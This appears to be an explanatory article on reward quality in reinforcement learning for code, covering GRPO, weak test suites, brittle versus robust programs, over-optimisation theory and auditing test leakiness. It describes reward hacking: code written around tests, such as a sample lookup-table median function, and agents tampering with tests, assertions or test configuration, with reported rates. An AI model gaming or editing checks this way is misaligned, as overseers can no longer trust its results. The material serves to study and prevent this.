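# Reward quality in reinforcement learning for code: telling robust code from code that only passes simple tests

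## How code is rewarded in training, and what makes code robust

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models now routinely use it to teach programming. The model writes programs, a procedure scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Code suits this method because a computer can run a program to check whether it works, without anyone having to read it.

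In practice, the score usually reflects whether a program gave the expected output on a handful of inputs, while the developer wants a program that does what the task requires on every input. If a program that works only on the tested inputs gets the same score as one that works on all of them, the model cannot learn the difference from training.

### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy, because the algorithm treats it as a probability distribution over programs. Each task consists of a prompt and a way to score answers. The policy attempts the task several times, and each attempt, from prompt to finished code, is called a rollout. A reward model gives each rollout a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with new tasks.

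Training produces too many answers for people to score. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each step used 32 questions from areas such as mathematics, coding and logic, and the model answered each question 16 times. Over 10,400 steps, it produced more than five million answers, all of which had to be scored.

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others on the same task. If a task has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

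$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

In words: take the rollout's reward, subtract the group's average, and divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. A positive advantage pushes the rollout's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size of the advantage sets how hard. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage rises to about 3.87. A rare success gets a very strong push, which is what one wants if the success is real. (The full objective also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Neither addition changes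 what counts as success.)

In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so training makes a program with nine good lines and one bad line more or less likely as a whole. When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, points out that such groups are common even when the scorer makes no mistakes.

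The formula has no term for correctness. Each r is whatever number the reward model returned, so, as Gupta and Joshi observe, GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including wrong answers.

### What produces the score

Broadly, a "reward model" is anything that turns a piece of code into a reward. Many papers use the term only for neural networks and call the wider class "verifiers". In the broad sense, there are three main kinds of reward model for code.

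The most common way to reward code is with a test suite. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version, a short function that writes the candidate program and the tests to a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, including when time runs out. The textbook warns that a production system must also run the code in a hardened sandbox with resource limits and no network access, since model-written code could do anything. The reward depends only on how the code behaves on the tested inputs, so two rollouts with the same result get the same reward however different their code is. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on scoring software agents, stresses this limitation.

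Good tests are harder to get than computing time. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe carefully curated tests as costly and limited in scale, and most such tests come from programming contests. Running the tests need not take up most of the time in a rollout. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), replacing test execution with static checking, which looks for defects without running the code, cut the time per rollout only from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds.

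A learned reward model is a neural network that takes the task and the code as text and outputs a score, without running the code. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of solutions to the same problem, teaching it to score the solution that passed all the tests above the one that did not. Scoring a candidate takes a single pass through the network. When they used it to pick the best of several candidates, the delay was about a tenth of that of methods that generate and run tests. The score is also a continuous number, so it can rank two programs that both pass. But the network learned from test results which code is better, and a policy can find and exploit its errors. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of this exploitation and because retraining the models takes a lot of computing power.

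The remaining option is a judge model, a general language model prompted to assess code, often against a written rubric. Alibaba's Qwen team describes one for web pages in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The judge receives the source code, screenshots of the rendered page and a checklist averaging 25.9 items, and scores each item from 0 to 10. A judge can assess things no test covers, such as layout, but it requires running a large model on every rollout. Letting the judge run commands and open files takes more compute still. An agent that the same team built to vet training tasks took about 27 turns per task in its most thorough configuration.

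None of these methods is good at everything. *The Verification Horizon* rates tests as easy to run and fairly hard to game, but limited to a small part of what the user wanted. Judge models come closer to the user's intent but are easier to exploit. Expert human review captures intent well and is hard to exploit, but it cannot keep up with millions of rollouts.

A reward model can accept wrong code (a false positive) or reject correct code (a false negative). False positives teach the policy to write wrong code, and false negatives discourage it from writing correct code. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the probability of a reward given that the code is wrong, and the false-negative rate as the probability of no reward given that the code is correct. Subtracting both rates from one gives Youden's index, a common summary of a scorer's quality. Both definitions require someone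 to choose a standard of correctness separate from the reward.

### Short functions and repository bug fixes

Much research on code rewards uses short, self-contained functions. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 974 such problems, called Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). For each one, crowdworkers wrote a short problem statement, a Python function that solves it, and three test cases, each an assertion of what the function should return for a given input. The problems suit entry-level programmers, and the median solution is five lines long. The original prompts included all three assertions, so they gave the model the exact inputs and outputs that would decide its score.

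Repository bug fixes are closer to professional work. The best-known collection is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a human-screened subset of the older SWE-bench benchmark. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. An agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files over many turns) gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, or set of edits.

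Two groups of tests then run. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution, the fix that the project's maintainers merged, so they check that the patch fixes the bug. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass before and after the reference fix, so they check that the patch has not broken something else. A patch must pass all the tests in both groups, and the agent sees none of them.

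Hiding the tests makes it harder to write code around them, but the agent may then have to guess what they check. OpenAI's example is an issue in the scikit-learn library about a setting that the code ignores. The hidden test passes only if the patch raises a deprecation warning with exact wording that isn't in the issue. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three people labelling each, and kept 500.

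The screening missed some flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a helper function by a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. All the frontier models that OpenAI probed could also reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes or task texts from their training data. SWE-bench Verified is therefore no longer a useful measure of the best models, and OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

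Training tasks use the same format. The Qwen team's pipeline takes a merged change from GitHub, separates the fix from the tests, restores the project to its state before the change and wraps it in a container with a script that returns pass or fail. The pipeline keeps a task only if the script fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. This check is useful, but it does not establish that the tests concern the bug in the task description. *The Verification Horizon* describes a task from PlasmaPy, a physics library, that asks for a fix to an import that fails when an optional package is missing. The tests check unrelated plasma calculations, so a patch that leaves the import broken can earn full reward.

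### Robust and brittle code

Robust code does what the task asks on all the inputs and conditions the task covers, including those that no test checks. Brittle code passes the tests behind the reward but fails on other inputs or conditions the task covers. Both terms describe how code behaves, regardless of how tidy or well commented it is.

Robust code handles edge cases, such as a list with one element or a string in which the same letter appears five times. Given invalid input, it does what the task specifies, which often means raising an error rather than returning a plausible number. It computes the answer from the input using general logic instead of special-casing particular inputs. In a larger project, it also keeps neighbouring functions working. Pass-to-pass tests check this, but only for behaviour that already has a test.

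Robust code only has to handle the inputs its task covers. If a task asks for the median of a list of numbers, a function that crashes on a list of words is not brittle. Real tasks are often vague about what they cover, and no test suite can settle what an ambiguous task meant. Austin and colleagues found MBPP problems as vague as a request to count the squares in a rectangle. They edited some problem statements and tests, discarded other problems, and ended up with a hand-checked subset of 426.

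### Four medians

Suppose the task description specifies a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, using the mean of the middle two values if the list has even length and raising an error if the list is empty. The reward comes from three tests, with the inputs [5], [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Here are four programs that pass all three.

```python
# Correct
def median(xs):
    if not xs:
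        raise ValueError("empty list")
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2

# Upper middle
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]

# Lookup table
def median(xs):
    known = {(5,): 5, (3, 1, 2): 2, (1, 2, 3, 4, 5): 3}
    return known.get(tuple(xs))

# Zero on empty
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
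    try:
        return s[m] if len(s) % 2 == 1 else (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
    except IndexError:
        return 0
```

All three test inputs are non-empty and have odd length, so the tests don't check the description's explicit rules for empty and even-length inputs.

| Program | Reward | [1, 2, 3, 4] (should give 2.5) | [] (should raise an error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2.5 | error |
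| Upper middle | 1 | 3 | error |
| Lookup table | 1 | None | None |
| Zero on empty | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |

If a GRPO group of 16 rollouts contains three copies of each of these programs and four programs that fail the tests, the average reward is 0.75, and all twelve passing rollouts get the same advantage, about 0.58. The update therefore reinforces the lookup table as strongly as the correct program. If the group contains no failing programs, every advantage is zero, and the correct program gains nothing over the others, no matter how long training continues.

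Adding one test does not fix this. A test on [1, 2, 3, 4] rejects the upper-middle program and the lookup table, but "zero on empty" still passes. A test on the empty list rejects "zero on empty" and the lookup table, but the upper-middle program passes by luck, because it looks for an element that does not exist and Python raises an error, as the test expects. Using both tests rejects all three brittle programs, but if the prompt shows the tests, a policy can still write a longer lookup table. Tests can also be too strict. A test that required specific wording in the error message would reject correct programs with a different message, much as the scikit-learn test does.

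### Incomplete code, code written around the tests, and tampering

The upper-middle program is a genuine but incomplete attempt at the problem. Austin and colleagues found a real example in an MBPP problem that asks for a function to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution they sampled from their best model passed the three tests but deleted all occurrences of the character. None of the test strings contained the character more than twice, so the tests could not detect the error. After writing harder tests for 50 problems, the researchers estimated that roughly 12% of apparent solutions had some such defect.

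The lookup table belongs to another category, code written around the tests, which makes no attempt to solve the general problem. MBPP supplied an example of this too, in a task that asks whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). Of the three assertions, only the one for 383 expected "true", and the model wrote a function that returned true for 383 and false for everything else. This was in 2021, the model had not been trained with reinforcement learning on tests, and Austin and colleagues considered such programs very rare.

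"Zero on empty" is harder to classify. The task requires an error, and the program contains extra code whose only effect is to suppress it. That code could reflect a habit of defensive programming or an attempt to prevent any crash during testing, and the code alone does not show which. The program is brittle under the definition either way. It may cause the most trouble of the three in use, because a caller receives a believable 0 where an error should have stopped the calculation.

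Tampering changes the tests or the machinery that runs them, rather than the program's logic. An agent with write access to a repository can weaken an assertion, update a file of expected outputs, mark a failing test to be skipped or edit the configuration that selects which tests run. In an automated review of rollouts by its Qwen-Turbo model, the Qwen team flagged changes to tests or expected outputs in 3.7% of rollouts, changes to the test machinery in 8.3%, and code fitted to visible tests in 30%. These labels are broad. One of the team's examples of test tampering is an agent that added a new test file to a copy of the Django web framework, possibly just to reproduce the bug.

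Writing code around the tests and tampering with them are both reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward model instead of doing the task. Incomplete code written in an honest attempt at the task is not reward hacking, although the reward model gives a false positive in all of these cases. The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. More and better-chosen test inputs will expose an incomplete program, and will also expose a lookup table if the policy cannot see them. They don't help if the agent can edit the tests, so the tests and the system that runs them must be kept where the agent cannot modify them.

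## Why a better optimiser cannot repair a flawed reward

The three brittle median functions earned the same reward as the correct one. A better training method would not separate the brittle functions from the correct one, even with more rollouts, more steps or a stronger model, and the reason is not specific to GRPO.

### Two programs with the same reward

Suppose two programs for the same task always receive the same reward, but one is robust and the other is brittle. Training would produce the same rewards whichever program was the robust one, so an algorithm that learns only from rewards would behave the same way in either case. Training may still shift the policy towards one of the programs, but which one it favours cannot depend on which is robust.

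For example, suppose a GRPO group of eight rollouts contains two robust programs, three brittle ones and three that fail even the weak tests.

| Program | Rollouts | Advantage with weak tests | Advantage with tests that reject brittle code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 2 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Brittle | 3 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Failing | 3 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The optimiser is the same in both columns. With the weak tests, five of eight rollouts pass, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Three of the five passing programs are brittle, so brittle code gets three fifths of the total upward push. With the stronger tests, only two rollouts pass, and each gets more than twice the push it had before. The brittle programs now lose probability along with the ones that failed the weak tests.

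A group of 800 rollouts in the same proportions gives the same advantages. Larger groups give more precise estimates of the advantages, and a better optimiser follows them more efficiently, but even a perfect optimiser would only find a policy whose average reward is 1, which a policy can reach by always writing robust code or by always writing lookup tables.

The argument assumes that the rewards are equal every time and that each task is considered alone. If the suite draws fresh random inputs for each rollout and a brittle program sometimes fails, its average reward is lower and training can use the difference. A single network also learns from thousands of tasks. If the tests on other tasks reject functions that mishandle empty lists, the policy may learn from those rewards to handle empty lists on the median task too.

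### The case that errors only cost time

Even a weak test suite rejects most wrong programs, so correct code earns more reward on average than wrong code. That difference may be enough for training to succeed, with errors in the reward only slowing it down. This is the most serious objection to treating the reward as the limit on what training can achieve, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) develops it into a mathematical theory.

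Suppose a rollout is wrong with probability w. A correct rollout earns a reward of 1 with probability T, and a wrong one does so with probability F, so Youden's index is J = T − F. The average reward is

$$q = (1-w)\,T + w\,F = T - Jw$$

and because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). By the GRPO formula, the expected advantage of a correct rollout in a large group is (T − q)/σ, which equals Jw/σ. For a wrong rollout it is (F − q)/σ, or −J(1 − w)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between them:

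$$E[A \mid \text{correct}] - E[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Since σ is positive, the sign of J alone decides which kind of rollout gains. For small update steps, the share of wrong rollouts then changes as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \propto -\frac{J}{\sigma}\, w^2 (1-w)^2$$

One factor of w(1 − w) arises because the gradient comes from comparing successful and failed rollouts. The other comes from converting a change in the network's raw scores into a change in probability. Learning is therefore slow when the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, and fastest in between.

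In the theory, if J is above zero, w falls towards zero and the policy ends up correct. If J is exactly zero, correct and wrong code have the same expected advantage and the policy only drifts at random. If J is below zero, wrong code gets a higher reward on average and the policy ends up producing it. Rad and colleagues saw the same change of direction at J = 0 in training runs where they artificially flipped rewards.

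In the first regime, the size of J affects only the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that a reward model with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one to make the same progress. If the reward model never rejects correct code, the share of wrong code eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, but if it sometimes does, the share shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The share goes to zero either way, so if Rad and colleagues are right about test suites, a developer with a leaky suite and a large computing budget has little to worry about.

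### When the same wrong program passes every time

The derivation treats each reward error as independent. In this model, a wrong program that earns a reward once will probably earn none the next time, and every wrong program has the same chance of earning one. Rad and colleagues build this in by assuming that all wrong "modes" (clusters of rollouts that amount to the same solution) have the same expected advantage.

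A test suite makes the same errors every time it runs. The median function that returns the upper of the two middle values for even-length lists will always pass the three odd-length tests. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on what the task and the answer contain. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but it can't learn to trigger random ones.

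Suppose 20% of a policy's attempts at a task are robust, 12% are brittle and 68% fail, and the tests reject only the failing programs. The tests accept all the correct code, so T is 1. They also accept the brittle code, which is 12 of the 80 percentage points of wrong code, so F is 0.15 and J is 0.85. Under the random-error theory, this is a very good reward model, and training should eliminate wrong code altogether.

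The average reward is 0.32 and σ is about 0.47. Robust and brittle programs both have an advantage of +1.46, and failing ones have −0.69. Averaged over all wrong programs, the advantage is −0.36, so the gap between correct and wrong code is 1.82, which equals J/σ in the formula. But the average for wrong code combines a large group of failing programs that training suppresses with a smaller group of brittle ones that it reinforces as strongly as correct code.

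As training removes the failing programs, brittle programs make up a growing share of the remaining wrong code. The table shows what happens if robust and brittle code keep their original ratio of five to three.

| Failing | Robust | Brittle | Share of wrong code that passes | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 20% | 12% | 15% | 0.85 |
| 34% | 41% | 25% | 42% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 56% | 34% | 77% | 0.23 |
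| 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% | 0 |

The tests are the same in every row, so J falls to zero because the policy has changed. At that point every rollout passes and learning stops, with more than a third of the code brittle. This is consistent with the equations of Rad and colleagues, who allow error rates to change over time and use J to give the direction of learning at each moment. A high J measured before training does not guarantee that training will end with robust code.

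Egashira and colleagues observed this on arithmetic problems, where they could compute the true answer and therefore measure the reward model's errors exactly. One of their checkers accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, almost every rollout earned a reward, and accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached with a correct checker. Another checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly sound reasoning and training levelled off. Accuracy collapsed when the word was "python", because the policy learned to write code and make up the output.

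The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but caused only a plateau. Systematic false negatives generally did less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the policy stopped using that format and then learned normally.

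In their survey, Gupta and Joshi also argue that whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start. They note that, for errors that a policy can exploit, nobody has yet produced a theory comparable to that of Rad and colleagues.

### Which passing program takes over

The table assumed that robust and brittle code keep their original ratio. GRPO need not preserve it. Rad and colleagues show that when several correct modes compete, the one that starts with the highest probability eventually displaces the others. If yᵢ is the share of mode i among the correct rollouts, then in the learning regime

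$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} \propto y_i \Big( y_i - \sum_j y_j^2 \Big)$$

A mode's share grows if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares, and shrinks otherwise. These modes all have the same advantage per rollout, but the policy samples the common ones more often, so training reinforces them more often and they become even more common.

Rad and colleagues derived this for correct programs, and extending it to brittle ones takes a short inference. A deterministic test suite always gives the same program the same result. If "correct" in their model is read as "passes these tests", the reward therefore has no errors and the error-free version of the model applies. The passing mode with the largest initial share should then take over, whether it is robust or brittle.

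In the running example, if all the robust code is one mode and all the brittle code another, their shares among passing programs are 0.625 and 0.375. The robust mode's share is above the sum of squares, 0.53, so it grows and training ends well. But there are often several good ways to solve a problem. Suppose the tests and the starting proportion of robust code stay the same, but the robust code consists of two equally common modes. The shares are then 0.3125, 0.3125 and 0.375, and the sum of squares is 0.336. Only the brittle mode's share is above that, so it grows at the expense of both robust modes.

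In real training, modes share the network's parameters, so reinforcing one can strengthen or weaken another. With small groups, chance also affects which mode grows fastest, and groups in which everything passes produce no update, so the takeover may stall partway. The theory cannot predict how often brittle modes start out more probable than robust ones on real tasks, so this has to be measured. It does suggest that GRPO's final figure can be above or below 62.5%, and that it depends on the initial probabilities of the passing programs rather than on their correctness.

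### Drawing more samples

A developer might instead leave the policy alone, draw many samples and keep one that passes. Here the limit is exact. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates and counts it as a failure if there are none. Let a be the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. With N samples, the probability of ending up with correct code is

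$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one sample passes, and a/s is the share of passing samples that are correct. More samples bring the factor in brackets close to 1 but do not change a/s, so their product approaches a/s. In the example, a is 0.20 and s is 0.32, so the limit is 62.5%.

| Samples | Robust result with weak tests | Robust result with perfect tests |
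|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 34% | 36% |
| 4 | 49% | 59% |
| 8 | 60% | 83% |
| 16 | 62% | 97% |
| No limit | 62.5% | 100% |

With two samples, the quality of the tests hardly matters. With 16, it accounts for nearly all the remaining failures.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) give experimental evidence for this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used MBPP and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, along with extended versions of both with many more tests. They kept the samples that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of passing samples that failed the extended tests. For several of these models, even the passing samples were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could close the gap.

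Stroebl and colleagues then attached a penalty to each wrong program the system returned. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computing. The models solve easy tasks within the first few attempts. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard task is more likely to be brittle, so further attempts become less and less worthwhile.

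The same limit applies to training data. Many developers build datasets by sampling solutions and keeping those that pass the tests. In the running example, 37.5% of such a dataset would be brittle code labelled as correct. Stroebl and colleagues expect this to limit reasoning models trained that way, though they did not train any to test this.

Iyengar used the same benchmarks but measured the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. On the original HumanEval tests, Iyengar's figure rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are closer to correct and harder for a few tests to catch. The two results are compatible because if a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 97% of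 its passing programs are still correct. Iyengar's result suggests that J may fall during training as a policy improves, even if the policy never learns to exploit any particular flaw. However, Iyengar compared finished models, not stages of one training run.

Repeating the check does not necessarily help either. A deterministic test suite gives the same result every time. Judge models vary more, but their errors overlap. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority of nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase. Majority voting did help on the science questions in GPQA, another benchmark, because most wrong answers there were not accepted by a majority of judges.

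### Over-optimising a learned reward model

Researchers who trained chat models on human preferences had already met this problem, and it can be worse than a plateau. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as an inexpensive substitute for human judgement and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored those policies.

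The true score rose and then fell, while the score the policy was optimising kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true score was close to d(α − βd). For reinforcement learning, it was close to d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models trained on more data allowed a higher peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

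Their analysis of the decline parallels the distinction between random and systematic errors. If a small model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the optimisation would select lucky noise, and the true score would rise more slowly than expected but still rise. Since it fell, the small models must have had errors of some other kind. Iyengar's formula for picking the top-scoring candidate shows one way the true score can fall. With many samples, success depends only on how reliable the reward model is at the very top of its range, where an overrated answer is most likely to end up. A pass/fail suite doesn't rank the answers that pass, which is why resampling with a fixed suite levels off on a single task instead of declining.

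When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from optimisation, and its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises other work in which more capable agents scored higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true goal. It also cites a general theorem that, apart from trivial cases, for any two reward functions that rank policies differently, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. For example, if brittle code rises from 12% to 80% and robust code falls from 20% to 15%, the pass rate nearly triples even though less of the code is robust.

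The problem persists even without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits them too, with GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for ground truth.

More recent work puts a number on how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true quality of the possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation v. If a developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most

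$$v\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds however the developer uses the comparisons, with or without a reward model. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the bound, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. This is a quantitative relative of the equal-reward argument.

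Aouad and colleagues ran experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. The prompts came from general chatbot use and only some involved code, so the figures may not apply to a reward model specialised in code.

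### What matters besides the reward

When the reward scores two programs equally, the policy's initial probabilities, or prior, determine how often it writes each one relative to the other. In the formula Aouad and colleagues give for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward. Two programs with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change. If the tests are too weak to tell robust programs from brittle ones, a base model that writes five robust programs for every brittle one will keep doing so under that ideal. Much of a trained model's robustness may therefore come from what it learned before reinforcement learning began.

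A strong prior can even make a useless reward look useful. Gupta and Joshi review experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies behaviours the model already has. Another is that the benchmark was in the model's training data, since the model could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their opening text. On either account, any improvement came from the model itself, because the random rewards carried no information about the right answers.

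Regularisation, mainly the KL penalty, limits how far the policy can move towards brittle code, but also how far it can move towards robust code. In Rad and colleagues' equations, training with a KL penalty settles between the starting policy and the one the reward favours. Where it settles depends on J, so with the penalty even random errors lower the final accuracy, and "rate, not fate" no longer holds exactly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. It did not improve the true score available at a given KL divergence, although they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

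Early stopping can help a great deal if quality rises before it falls. In the idealised equations for the three-mode example, the share of robust code rises at first as the failing programs disappear, then falls as the brittle mode takes over. Stopping near the peak would keep most of the benefit. The developer needs a separate measure of quality to find the peak, because the pass rate, and so the reward, rises throughout.

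Training can reinforce only the programs that the policy writes during exploration. In Rad and colleagues' model, a mode that starts with zero probability never appears, so if the policy never writes a robust solution, it will not learn to write one even with perfect tests. More varied attempts are more likely to include a robust solution, but they can also include new ways to pass the tests without solving the task. Gupta and Joshi point out that some policies avoid reward hacking only because they are too weak to produce the necessary trick.

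The reward is a bottleneck in the sense that it limits what the model can learn from training about the difference between programs that the reward scores alike. It does not cap the quality of the finished model, which may be robust because of its prior or other tasks. The reward is also not always the tightest limit. While 68% of the attempts in the running example still fail, a better optimiser can roughly triple the share of robust code without any change to the tests. Once nearly every attempt passes, almost all the remaining errors are in programs that pass the tests, and further optimisation can use only the differences in how often the policy already writes each program.

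## Measuring how often a test suite accepts wrong code

How far a weak test suite limits training depends on how much brittle code it accepts, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The simplest method is to sample programs from the policy and check whether the ones that pass are correct. A harsher method is to have a strong model deliberately write wrong programs that pass. The two methods can give very different figures because sampling estimates how often the policy would earn reward for wrong code now, while the harsher method estimates how easily the policy could learn to earn it.

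### Sampling from the untrained policy

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, audited the MBPP tests in four steps:

1. Sample 16 solutions to each task from the model before any reinforcement learning.
2. Run the tests that will supply the reward.
3. Run a stronger test suite on the same solutions.
4. For each task, take the solutions that pass the reward tests and work out what share of them fail the stronger suite.

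A task's leakiness is the share of solutions passing the reward tests that fail the stronger suite. If 12 of the 16 solutions pass the reward tests and 3 of those 12 fail the stronger suite, the leakiness is 25%. If no solution passes the reward tests, leakiness is undefined. The audit requires one round of sampling and some test runs.

Zhang used the original MBPP tests (about 3 per task) as the reward tests and the extended MBPP+ set (about 105 per task) as the stronger suite. Across all tasks, 15.3% of the programs that passed the reward tests failed MBPP+. About two thirds of tasks had no such failures.

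A measured leakiness of zero can be misleading when few samples pass the reward tests. If four pass and all four also pass the stronger suite, the true leakiness could still be as high as 60% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With one passing sample, it could be as high as 98%. Zhang later got many more programs per task from training runs and found wrong code that passed the reward tests on 74 tasks the audit had marked as clean. Developers who care about individual tasks should therefore draw extra samples where few pass.

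The audit transfers fairly well from one model to another. Zhang repeated it with models from two other families, and per-task leakiness correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between families. The audit also predicted where training would later reward wrong code. But all three models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Iyengar's comparison suggests that wrong code from a stronger model passes weak tests more often. Repeating the audit as the policy improves would therefore be sensible.

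### Where the stronger tests come from

MBPP+ comes from EvalPlus, a tool that Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* EvalPlus shows ChatGPT a task's reference solution and a few existing inputs, and asks for new inputs that probe difficult cases. A simple program then produces many variants of these by adding 1 to a number or subtracting 1, dropping or repeating an item in a list, or replacing part of a string. Each task has assertions about valid inputs, such as n > 0, and EvalPlus discards inputs that violate them. It then runs the reference solution on each remaining input to get the expected output.

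Since nobody has to work out the answers by hand, a test suite can be made much larger. For HumanEval, the average rose from 9.6 tests per task to 764. Measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%, and two open models that had ranked below ChatGPT moved above it. One HumanEval task asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep its order. With the original test inputs, the output happened to be in the right order, but an extra input exposed the mistake.

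Running hundreds of tests per rollout can take a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a smaller set that is nearly as effective. They kept about 16 tests per task, just enough to exercise the same branches of the reference solution as the full set, catch the same planted bugs and reject the same wrong programs from other models.

### When the extra test is wrong

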